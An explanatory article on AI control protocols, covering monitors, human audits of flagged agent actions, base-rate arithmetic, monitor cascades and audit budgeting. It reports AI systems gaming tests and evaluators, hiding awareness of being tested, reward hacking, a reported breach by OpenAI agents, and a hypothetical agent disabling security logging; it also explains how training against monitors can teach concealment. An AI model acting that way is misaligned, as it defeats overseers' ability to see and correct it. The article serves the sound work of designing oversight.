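# AI control protocols with human audits of behaviour that monitors flag

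## What AI control is and where human audits fit

AI control refers to measures that keep the use of an AI system safe even if the system has aims its developers did not intend. Most are old measures from computer security, such as limits on what a system can access, automated monitoring, human inspection, and a way to stop the system or undo its work. AI control is unusual because its designers develop each measure on the assumption that the AI system may work against the people in charge of it, and ask whether the measure would still work.

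The systems in question are mostly AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text for someone to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines an agent as a system that uses tools and interacts with its environment "to pursue goals with little to no human oversight" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The lack of oversight is worrying because a person can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but when an agent deletes the wrong database, the data is gone before anyone reads about it.

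An AI system undermines human control when it weakens people's ability to see what it is doing, correct it or stop it, for example by giving false information about its actions or resisting shutdown. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a serious loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access to do harm.

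Ordinary training can produce this propensity even if nobody involved is malicious. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a wrong goal that fitted every training example. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, without improving the answers. That result is directly relevant to human audits, which also rely on a person's judgement of an AI system's work.

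Developers plan for unintended aims because they have no reliable way to rule them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Some models can also now tell when they are being tested. The report cites the evaluation company Apollo Research, which saw so many signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could give no reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

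Experts disagree about how much danger follows. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others think catastrophe is implausible, either because they expect AI systems never to become capable enough or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The monitoring argument depends on control working, so it is a poor reason to worry less about control.

In February 2026 the safety report described the relevant behaviours as appearing in rudimentary form, in laboratory settings. That summer OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident helped prompt the changes described in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the incident, together with early evidence about the hacking abilities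 of its coming model Astra, had "added urgency" to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also extends the company's risk process to some models in internal use, where the risk comes from models getting round oversight. The company has to contain a model that commits a breach, even though the breach does not reveal what the model was aiming at, if anything.

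### Alignment and control

Alignment means shaping what an AI system aims at, so that it uses its abilities as humans intend, while control means limiting what the system can do, whatever its aims. Similarly, a bank tries to hire honest cashiers but also counts the tills, and the count is useful because it doesn't depend on how well the hiring went.

Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open scientific problem and the field of AI control "nascent". Control restrictions also make an agent less useful while they are in place. For example, blocking an agent's internet access prevents it from leaking information online, but also from booking a flight.

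The word "control" comes from engineering, where it means keeping a running system behaving as desired despite disturbances, usually through a feedback loop. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, which affects the next measurement. In AI control, the monitor measures the system's behaviour, a person often compares the result with what is wanted, and the correction is to stop or reverse an action. The analogy is imperfect because harmfulness, unlike temperature, is not a single number that a cheap instrument can measure well. An AI system, unlike a heating system, can also change in response to the instrument that measures it. Bengio and colleagues warn in the Singapore Consensus that developers who train an AI system on its monitor's readings risk making the monitor less reliable.

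Their definition of control is broad, covering any monitoring and intervention after a system has been built, even a filter on a chatbot's replies. They treat controlling systems that may try to undermine that control as a separate and harder research problem, which is the subject of AI control in the narrower sense.

### The four parts of a control protocol

A control protocol sets four things: permissions (what an agent may do), a monitor (what watches it), a human audit (when a person reviews its behaviour) and a response (what follows).

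Permissions determine what the agent can access. They usually follow the principle of least privilege, which gives the agent only the access its current task needs and adjusts that access as the task changes. A sandbox is a strict version of this, a closed environment from which the agent cannot directly affect the outside world.

The monitor is an automated system, often another AI model, that scores how suspicious the agent's behaviour is. It may read the requests the agent receives, the agent's outputs, the reasoning the agent writes before acting (its "chain of thought"), or the agent's internal computations. When the score is high enough, the monitor flags the case as one that may need human attention.

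An audit is a person's examination of one such case, ending in a verdict. (Elsewhere in AI governance the word usually means a formal review of whether a whole organisation or system meets some standard.)

The response is the action that follows the verdict, from a note in a log to a full shutdown. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM that begins with slowing the agent's use of tools, then moves to isolating sensitive resources and ends with a kill switch. They also report that developers increasingly think they need a way to undo what an agent has already done, as well as a way to stop it.

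Suppose a software company asks a coding agent to speed up its login page. The agent can read the company's code, edit a separate copy of it and run tests there. It has no access to customer data or to the servers behind the live site. The agent proposes changes to four files. Three deal with the login page. The fourth sets which events the security log records, and the agent's edit would stop the log from recording failed login attempts.

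The monitor reads the request, the commands that the agent ran and the proposed change, then flags the case for an engineer to review. Recording every failed login takes time, so the edit could be a clumsy attempt at optimisation, but it would also stop the company from noticing someone guessing passwords. The verdict is about the change, which the company should not accept either way, so the engineer does not have to work out why the agent made it. The engineer reverts the fourth file, keeps the other three and withdraws the agent's permission to edit logging settings. If another part of the code had already been recording failed logins, the engineer would have kept all four files and marked the flag as a false alarm.

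Much of the protection in this story was in place before anyone reviewed the agent's work. The agent could edit only a copy, so the engineer could reject its proposal without having to repair any damage.

OpenAI announced an arrangement roughly like this in August 2026. Classifiers, which are programs that sort their input into categories, monitor a model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The arrangement covers all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and every run of Astra. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and this figure covers only computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*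 reports that a flagged process halts unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Halting by default suits research, where a halted run mostly means lost time and money, but it would be much less suitable for an agent that helps to run a power grid.

### Why people cannot approve every action

The simplest protocol would have a person review every action, with no monitor, but an agent can act much faster than a person can review. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds runs 360 in an hour, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each needs six hours to check them. More agents would add to this load, and the volume of AI work is growing. Bengio and colleagues call having a "human in the loop", a person who approves actions before they happen, "often impractical" for this reason among others. People also tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and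 those who face a constant stream of approval requests begin to approve them without checking.

The remaining task is to choose which actions people look at and when. Bengio and colleagues list four forms of oversight in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus.

Approval beforehand still makes sense for selected actions. Singapore's official framework for agents calls for it when an action is high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, or crosses a boundary the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, asks for confirmation before steps with real-world consequences. Other developers have users confirm a whole plan before the agent starts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). Approval beforehand is the only form of oversight in which human review always comes before any harm. However, the agent has to wait for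 approval, and it may still carry out a sound plan badly.

Under live supervision, a person watches the agent work and can step in. Operator has a "watch mode" of this kind for sensitive sites such as email. Anthropic measured how people use its agents and found that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted more often. This looks like a shift from approval towards supervision, though interrupting more often doesn't mean interrupting at the right moments. Supervision occupies a person for as long as the agent runs, and it can't stop a harmful action that takes a fraction of a second.

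In batch review, a person reviews a set of finished actions together, such as a day's changes to a program. No action has to wait for approval, and the reviewer may notice a pattern that no single action would show. But the actions have already happened, so the method suits work that people can undo.

In AI-assisted review, an automated system reads most or all of what the agent does and passes a small part of it to people. Human audits of flagged behaviour are a form of this review. A monitor can read every action even when people have time for very few, but relying on it means depending on a further AI system whose alignment nobody has verified. Bengio and colleagues worry that developers, who increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, may lose their understanding of how that oversight works. An engineer who audits a flag checks the monitor's judgement as well as the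 agent's, which helps only with the cases the monitor flagged.

These forms of oversight can be combined. In the login example, a monitor flagged the change and a human then reviewed it before it took effect, which combined AI-assisted review with prior approval. If the agent had been editing the live site, the same flag would have led to an audit after the fact, and the outcome would have depended on how quickly the company could undo the edit.

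The companion report also favours graduated autonomy, in which operators relax the approval rules for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible for an agent that merely makes mistakes, but a good record on small tasks is weaker evidence about an agent that might behave differently when more is at stake. The report's practices are for agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. It explicitly excludes agents that pursue the wrong goals while working exactly as engineered.

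### How common monitoring is, and how far to trust it

Monitoring of some kind is already normal. In the February 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe monitoring and intervention tools as "widely used" and able to prevent many kinds of unintentional harm. By July, the Singapore Consensus called them "nearly ubiquitous" among the most advanced AI systems, though it added that their rigour varies. That variation matters because "monitoring" can mean anything from a filter that blocks abusive language in a chatbot to a system that reads every command an agent runs.

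Both groups also call these tools imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them. This is a problem for AI control, which prepares for a case that resembles a deliberate attack more than an accident, so a good record against accidents may not carry over. The standard advice is defence-in-depth, which means stacking several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Human audit is one such layer. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, and Bengio and colleagues noted in their 2025 update that sophisticated attacks aimed at each layer in turn can get through several of them.

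The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yoshua Bengio chaired one and sat on the steering committee of the other, and the Singapore report drew on the safety report. Their verdicts on monitoring are also qualitative. Bengio and colleagues count the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use among the main difficulties for policymakers, and they add that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Outsiders can find out whether a company monitors its agents far more easily than they can find out what share of harmful actions the monitor flags.

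## How a monitor flags behaviour, and why most flags are false alarms

The share of harmful actions that a monitor flags depends first on what the monitor can read. In the login example, it could read the request, the agent's commands and the proposed change, but not the agent's written reasoning or internal activity.

### What a monitor reads

Actions are the most direct evidence, because a log of commands, edits and messages records what the agent did. But few actions are harmful in themselves. Switching off logging, for example, is routine maintenance when the user has asked for it, so the monitor also needs the user's request. It often needs the history of the whole task too, because steps that look normal individually can do harm together.

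Outputs are what the agent gives people, such as an answer or a summary of finished work. They are most useful when a monitor can compare them with the agent's actions. If the coding agent had told the company only that it had sped up the login page, such a monitor could have detected that the summary left out the logging edit.

In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues also list the computing hardware on which a model trains or runs. Hardware readings can help confirm that a model is running where and how it should, but they provide very little evidence about whether a particular file edit was harmful.

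The chain of thought can settle questions that the action leaves open. If the coding agent had written that recording failed logins was slowing down the page, the engineer would have had some reason to think the edit was clumsy rather than hostile. This only works if models reason in writing, and they may be doing less of that. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, therefore regards monitoring of internal activity as more urgent.

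A language model's internal activity consists of activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes from text and transforms layer by layer to produce the next word. Activations can hold information that never appears in the text the model writes. They are also the hardest material to use, because a person needs a tool to interpret thousands of numbers, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to them.

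### From fixed rules to readers of internal activity

The simplest monitor is a list of fixed rules, such as one that flags every edit to a file that controls logging. That rule would have caught the login edit with very little computation, and the engineer could have seen at once why it fired. Designers have decades of experience with such rules in intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that searches a system's records for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) warns designers against any rule that harmless activity might trigger, including activity that did not exist when they wrote the rule. A rule broad enough to catch variations on a known attack will also flag more innocent work. This is a serious problem when monitoring agents, because the same agent may repair a login page one day and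 reorganise a database the next.

Instead of using rules, an intrusion detection system can flag whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. This can detect an attack that nobody foresaw, but Axelsson points out that it requires a well-founded idea of normal behaviour. A company that has just given its agents a new kind of task does not have one yet.

A trained classifier learns to tell harmful cases from harmless ones using examples that people have labelled. It handles variation much better than a rule does and still runs quickly. However, companies have plenty of records of ordinary agent work and few of agents doing serious damage, so they have to invent most of the harmful examples. The classifier may then learn to detect features that only the invented examples share.

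Developers can build a monitor without examples by giving a general-purpose language model the record of what the agent did and a written description of what to look for, then asking for a judgement. They can change the policy by rewriting a paragraph, and the model can generate a one-sentence explanation of each flag, which saves the auditor time. This approach is expensive because a large model has to process everything the agent read and wrote.

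*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor conversations with less computation. After Claude answers a user, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation so far. Claude has already processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, so the only extra computation is for the instruction and a few words of output. The assessment states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether Claude refused, how urgently a person should review the case, and why. Anthropic uses the method to find people who misuse Claude, so Claude is mostly assessing someone else's intentions. In AI control, the model itself is under suspicion, which makes its assessment of its own conduct less trustworthy.

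The remaining option is to read a model's internal activity, usually with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input instead of text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in training or in a test without doing the task as intended. The company built probes to detect this behaviour in real time. It considers the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face an extreme case, in which, by its account, hundreds of OpenAI agents were looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire sells monitors of this kind, so it has an interest in the result. A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect, so one for reward hacking may give no warning of an agent that leaks customer data.

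Some tools go further and translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the information in the activation.

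This procedure does not directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative during training in all three Claude models they tried. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The model's outputs and written reasoning would not have revealed that belief. The researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods.

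By December 2026 Anthropic was running monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey judges that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, whereas fully explaining its mechanisms has proved difficult. Lindsey also judges that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution is easier to believe because Anthropic built the tools and would benefit from a more favourable verdict. For now, a sensible company would use them to add flags to those from its other monitors, and would not clear a case because the translation looked innocent.

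### The score and the threshold

Whatever it reads, a monitor usually turns it into a score, say from 0 to 100, and flags the action if the score reaches a threshold. (A fixed rule is the limiting case, with only two possible scores.)

A monitor's catch rate is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, which is usually far larger.

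Suppose that the software company tests its monitor on 10,000 harmless actions and on 100 harmful ones that its engineers have written for the purpose. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged (of 100) | Harmless actions flagged (of 10,000) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 1 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 80 | 65 | 10 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 1% |
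| 40 | 97 | 1,000 | 97% | 10% |
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 catches seven more harmful actions but adds 900 false alarms. Raising it from 60 to 80 removes nine tenths of the false alarms but misses 25 more harmful actions. The best threshold depends on how much damage a missed action does, what an audit costs and how many audits people have time for.

Plotting these pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical axis, gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A monitor that flagged actions at random would follow the diagonal between these corners, because it would flag harmful and harmless actions at the same rate. A useful monitor's curve lies above the diagonal. Changing the threshold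 only moves the company along the same curve, so the company needs a better monitor to catch more harmful actions at the same false-alarm rate.

People often summarise the curve by the area beneath it. For rare harms this can mislead, because most of the area comes from false-alarm rates too high for any company to tolerate. At a rate of 10 percent, an agent fleet that takes 100,000 actions a day would produce about 10,000 false alarms daily. A monitor's usefulness depends on how steeply the curve climbs at its far left edge, and two monitors with the same area can differ greatly there.

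### Why most flags are false

The monitor does very well in the test at a threshold of 60, where nearly half of the 190 actions it flags are harmful. The company should expect a much smaller share in real use, because the test included one harmful action for every hundred harmless ones, and harmful actions are probably much rarer in real work.

Suppose the company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01 percent. (These figures are illustrative. A real company would not know its base rate, and would run the monitor partly to find out.) With a catch rate of 90 percent, the monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The engineers receive about 1,009 flags, of which 9, or about 0.9 percent, are true.

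Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, generalises this calculation. An action can end up with a flag in two ways. It can be harmful and caught, which happens with a probability equal to the base rate times the catch rate. Or it can be harmless and set off a false alarm, which happens with a probability equal to one minus the base rate, times the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are true is the probability of a harmful action with a flag, divided by the probability of any flag:

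share of true flags = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

In the example, the top of the fraction is 0.0001 × 0.9, or 0.00009. The bottom is that number plus 0.9999 × 0.01, or 0.010089 in all. The result is again 0.9 percent.

The same rule can be written in terms of odds, which makes the monitor's contribution easier to see. Before the monitor reads an action, the odds that the action is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 90. The odds become 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. The flag is strong evidence of harm, but the action is still almost certainly harmless. Engineers who audited 1,009 random actions a day would find one harmful action every ten days on average. If they audited the flagged actions instead, and recognised the harmful ones, they would find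 nine a day.

Improving the catch rate hardly changes the share of flags that are true. If the monitor caught all 10 harmful actions with the same false-alarm rate, the share would be 1 percent. If the catch rate stayed at 90 percent and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent, the share would be 8 percent (9 true flags among about 109). For half of the flags to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or about one in 11,000 harmless actions.

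The company cannot reach that 8 percent just by raising the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, its current monitor has a catch rate of 65 percent, so the engineers would see about 6 or 7 true flags a day among a little over 100 flags, and would lose the other two or three. To keep all nine, the company needs a monitor with a higher catch rate at the same false-alarm rate.

About 98,991 actions go unflagged each day and only one of them is harmful, so each has a 99.999 percent probability of being harmless. That figure mostly reflects how rare harm is, since the probability was already 99.99 percent before the monitor read anything. A monitor can reach it while missing a tenth of all harmful actions.

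The assumption of ten harmful actions a day is also high for the cases AI control is meant to handle. If a serious attempt to undermine the company's control happened once every hundred days, the same monitor would raise about 100,000 false alarms for each attempt.

### Intrusion alarms and bank alerts

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson considered a small network with a couple of dozen users, which might produce a million log records a day. Suppose there are two attempted intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, so that 20 of the million records are signs of an intrusion. If a detector caught all 20 and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be true. With a more realistic catch rate of 70 percent, 58 percent of its alarms would be true. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2 percent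 would be true, even if the detector caught all 20 records. Axelsson doubted that even rule-based detectors could achieve a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching half of the intrusions.

Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs to this calculation were assumptions. His prediction that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them was also an assumption, although later research on tired reviewers is relevant to it. He also warned that measured rates can be misleading. Some intrusion detectors had low false-alarm rates in a published trial, but their developers had practised beforehand on data very similar to the trial's. A company that tests an AI monitor on cases its own engineers wrote may likewise measure a lower false-alarm rate than it would see in real use.

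The later paper *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same difficulty. Even with a good detector, the person behind an alarm may be more likely to be a normal user than a hacker. A company that acts on every alarm pays heavily for false ones, and a company that ignores alarms gets no benefit from the detector. The paper tries to solve this problem by changing the policy for responding to alarms rather than the detector. Control protocols put a human audit between a flag and its consequences for the same reason.

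Banks have counts of how many alerts lead to a report. US law requires them to report suspicious transactions, and many use software that raises alerts for staff to review. GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, examined the costs at 11 banks in its 2020 report on the Bank Secrecy Act. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, of which 60 led to an investigation and nine, or about 0.1 percent, led to a report to the authorities. Across the 11 banks, monitoring and investigating accounted for an average of about 83 percent of the cost of suspicious-activity reporting, and writing and filing the reports accounted for about 7 percent.

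That example covers one bank in one year, and the nine reports reflect its staff's judgement. A report does not prove a crime, and some of the alerts that the bank dismissed may have been genuine. The work can still be useful despite the low yield. In GAO's survey of federal law enforcement staff, an estimated 93 percent of those who used bank reports to start investigations found relevant reports that identified possible new suspects at least occasionally. Those reports include routine filings on large cash transactions, so the figure overstates what the alerts alone contributed.

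### Putting a cheap monitor in front of a costly one

Zhang and colleagues reported their results for conversations with Claude Fable 5 in October 2026 at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so that rate may not be too pessimistic for a modern language model, even though such a model can use far more context than the detectors of 1999. If one monitor cannot do much better at a tolerable cost, a company can use two in sequence, an arrangement called a cascade. A cheap monitor reads everything and passes whatever looks at all suspicious to a more expensive monitor, which reads only that. OpenAI's arrangement from August 2026 is a cascade in which classifiers hand suspicious activity to an automated investigator.

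Suppose that the software company sets the threshold of its cheap monitor low, so that it flags 95 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of harmless ones. About 5,010 of the day's 100,000 actions then go to the costly monitor, which flags 95 percent of the harmful actions it receives and 2 percent of the harmless ones. People receive about 109 flags, of which about 9 are for harmful actions. The cascade catches 90 percent of harmful actions and flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, a combination that neither monitor achieves alone. If the costly monitor is fifty times as expensive per action, the cascade costs about 7 percent as much as running the costly monitor on every action.

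A cascade's weakness is that the second monitor never checks what the first one lets through. Zhang and colleagues compared Claude's self-assessments with the assessments of a stronger classifier, a language model with its own instructions. Self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of those it gave high priority. As the first stage of a cascade, self-assessment would therefore miss 22 percent of the conversations that the stronger classifier would flag, including 6 percent of the high-priority ones. However, these figures measure agreement between two AI systems, and some of the conversations in the 22 percent may have been false alarms. The stronger classifier can also miss things. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had not identified.

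The example also assumes that the costly monitor rarely flags the harmless actions that the cheap one flagged by mistake. Those actions are harder to judge than average, and both monitors may wrongly flag the same features, such as any edit that touches a security log. If the costly monitor flagged 20 percent of them instead of 2 percent, people would again receive about 1,000 false alarms a day. The company therefore has to test the costly monitor on the cases that the cheap one sends to it, because a general test will overstate how well it does on them.

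Scoring whole tasks instead of single actions can also raise the share of flags that are true. If the 100,000 actions belong to 1,000 tasks, and the 10 harmful actions fall in 10 different tasks, then 1 percent of tasks contain something harmful. A monitor that scored whole tasks with a catch rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would flag about 19 tasks a day, and 9 of these flags would be true. Some of this gain is real, because a monitor that sees a whole task can judge each step in context. But some of it comes only from counting tasks instead of actions, and each audit now covers a hundred actions. The false-alarm rate will also be hard to keep at 1 percent, because the monitor has a hundred chances to find something odd in each harmless task.

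### What a score of 50 means

So far the scores have only had to rank actions correctly. A company may also want to read them as probabilities, for instance to weigh a small chance of a disaster against a large chance of a nuisance, or to compare scores from two monitors. The monitor then has to be calibrated, which means, for example, that 20 percent of the actions it scores as 20 percent likely to be harmful are harmful.

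An ROC curve does not show whether a monitor's scores are calibrated. If the company halved every score and the threshold, the monitor would flag the same actions and the curve would not change, but the scores, read as probabilities, would imply half the chance of harm. Similarly, if a language model instructed to score actions gives one 70 out of 100, this does not mean that 70 percent of such actions are harmful. Developers have to check the scores against known cases and, if necessary, convert them into probabilities.

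Calibration also depends on the base rate. If the company calibrates its monitor on the test in which one action in 101 was harmful, a certain score might correspond to a 50 percent chance of harm. In daily use, the odds that an action is harmful are about a hundred times lower before the monitor scores it, so the same score corresponds to a chance of about 1 percent. The company can correct for this by dividing the odds by a hundred, but only if it knows the real base rate and harmful actions in use resemble those in the test, and it cannot be certain of either.

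Verdicts from human audits are the natural evidence for checking the correction, but they accumulate slowly. With nine true flags a day spread over the whole range of scores above the threshold, it takes weeks to tell whether a score that should correspond to a 5 percent probability really does. There are no verdicts below the threshold unless people also audit some actions that the monitor did not flag.

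### How a monitor's accuracy can decline

All these calculations rely on the catch rate in use matching the rate measured in a test. An AI system that works against its overseers may behave in ways its monitor fails to recognise, so the company should treat a 90 percent catch rate on test cases as an optimistic estimate for such a system.

Developers can also make a monitor less useful by accident if they respond to repeated flags by training the model to get low scores from it. A model's score can fall because it has stopped the behaviour or because the behaviour no longer looks suspicious to the monitor, and training rewards both equally. Training can therefore teach the model to hide the behaviour even if the model has no plan to deceive. Bengio and colleagues describe this effect in research on written reasoning. Feedback based on a model's chain of thought may lead the model to conceal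 the suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted outputs, which deprives developers of a good way to detect the problem.

Developers most want to get rid of reward hacking in training, where it arises, and a probe like Goodfire's that detects it in real time would be a convenient source of penalties. But using the probe to penalise the model could make the probe less accurate. A more cautious developer would use its flags to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and would keep at least one other monitor out of training altogether to check whether the behaviour had really gone. Even this approach selects to some extent for models that the monitors do not flag, if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the flags stop.

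The software company would find it hard to notice such a decline from the number of flags. If training against the monitor cut its catch rate from 90 to 50 percent without changing its false-alarm rate, the engineers would receive about 1,005 flags a day instead of about 1,009.

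## How a limited audit budget is spent

At a threshold of 60, the software company's monitor flags about 1,009 actions a day, and about nine of them are harmful. The company has to decide how many of those flags its engineers will audit, and which ones. Auditing more flags stops more harmful actions but takes more engineering time.

### When a single audit is worth its cost

An audit prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the auditor recognises it as harmful. The company should therefore audit an action if

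probability of harm × loss × auditor's catch rate > cost of the audit

Suppose an audit costs $50, an uncaught harmful action costs the company $100,000, and auditors recognise 80 percent of the harmful actions they examine. Auditing an action that was certain to be harmful would save $80,000 on average. Since $50 is one 1,600th of $80,000, the company should audit any action with a probability of harm above about 1 in 1,600.

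The average flagged action is well above that cut-off. Its probability of harm is about 1 in 112, so auditing it saves about $710 on average. Auditing an unflagged action, which has about a 1 in 99,000 probability of harm, saves an average of 81 cents.

The company has to apply the rule to the flags it would gain or lose by moving the threshold, because the average over all flags can mislead. If it lowered the threshold to 40, the average flag would still have about a 1 in 1,030 chance of being harmful and would still seem worth auditing. But the roughly 9,000 added flags would include only 0.7 harmful actions a day, or about 1 in 13,000. Auditing them would cost $450,000 a day and avert about $56,000 of losses.

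The cut-off also depends heavily on the loss. If a harmful action costs $1,000, an audit is worthwhile only when the chance that the action is harmful is above 1 in 16. If it costs $10 million, the cut-off falls to 1 in 160,000, and even unflagged actions are worth auditing. The company would then need more than 3,000 engineers to audit everything its agents did, so it should look for a way to make the loss smaller, such as keeping backups or withdrawing the permission that allows such an expensive action.

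This simplified rule assumes that the audit comes early enough to prevent the whole loss, and it leaves out the downside of blocking harmless work by mistake. It also leaves out the value of deterring later misbehaviour and of what the company learns from the audit.

### Five hundred audits for a thousand flags

A company usually has a fixed number of auditors. Suppose they can do 500 audits a day. At 15 minutes each, the audits take 125 hours, which is full-time work for about 16 people.

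The engineers could pick 500 of the 1,009 flags at random. They would examine about 4.5 of the nine harmful actions and recognise about 3.6. Or the company could raise the threshold to 70, where the monitor catches 70 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of harmless ones. That gives about 407 flags, seven of them on harmful actions, and the engineers can audit them all.

| Threshold | Flags a day | Audits a day | Harmful actions found a day |
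|---|---|---|---|
| 60, auditing 500 flags at random | 1,009 | 500 | 3.6 |
| 70, auditing every flag | 407 | 407 | 5.6 |
| 60, auditing every flag | 1,009 | 1,009 | 7.2 |

With the stricter threshold, the monitor flags less of the harmful behaviour, but the protocol as a whole catches more of it and leaves 93 audits unused. Choosing at random from the longer list ignores the monitor's scores, which indicate which flags are most suspicious.

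Auditing all 1,009 flags would take about 32 people. This would require 602 more audits than the stricter threshold and find 1.6 more harmful actions, so each extra find would take about 376 audits and cost about $18,800. Each find averts a $100,000 loss, so on these figures the company should hire more auditors.

After staff cuts at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, one official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the agency might stop using an AI model that prioritises tax returns for audit, because it might no longer have the staff to do the audits (Government Executive, 2026). Fewer audits also leave the IRS with less data for training new models or adjusting existing ones. A company that cuts its auditors can likewise expect to find less harm and to have fewer verdicts with which to improve its monitor.

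Instead of hiring, the company could use a better monitor. The two-stage cascade described earlier also catches 90 percent of harmful actions but produces only about 109 flags a day, so the engineers could find the same 7.2 harmful actions with 900 fewer audits. If the company would otherwise audit every flag, the second monitor is worth up to $45,000 a day.

### Choosing by score or by stakes

The simplest way to use a fixed audit budget is to audit the highest-scoring flags first and work down until it runs out. With 500 audits, the engineers would cover all 407 flags scoring 70 or above and 93 of those between 60 and 70, finding about 5.8 harmful actions a day.

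Auditing the highest-scored flags first works only as well as the scores rank the flags. In the company's figures, about 1 in 600 flags scored between 70 and 80 is harmful, compared with about 1 in 300 between 60 and 70. If that pattern is real, the engineers would find more harmful flags, about 6.2 a day, by auditing everything at 80 or above and then skipping to those between 60 and 70. But the pattern depends on only 25 harmful test cases and could easily be due to chance. The company should count audit verdicts for each band of scores before it changes the order.

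Ranking by score also ignores how much is at stake. One flagged action might have a 5 percent chance of harm on a disposable test server, where the company can lose at most $500, while another has a 0.5 percent chance of destroying customer records worth $2 million. The expected loss is at most $25 for the first and $10,000 for the second, but an engineer who audits in order of score would check the test server first.

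Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, studied the same choice in tax audits. They trained models on about 72,000 audits of randomly selected US taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, then used each model to choose 0.644 percent of taxpayers to audit. One kind of model predicted whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and the other predicted the amount understated. Choosing by the predicted amount brought in significantly more revenue and moved audits towards people with high incomes, who are more likely to owe large sums.

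For an agent, the company could estimate the amount at stake from what the action touches. It might assign a high figure to customer data, the live site and security settings, and a low one to test files. Rough categories are enough to separate $500 from $2 million. However, the monitor's scores have to be calibrated, because the company multiplies them by these dollar amounts.

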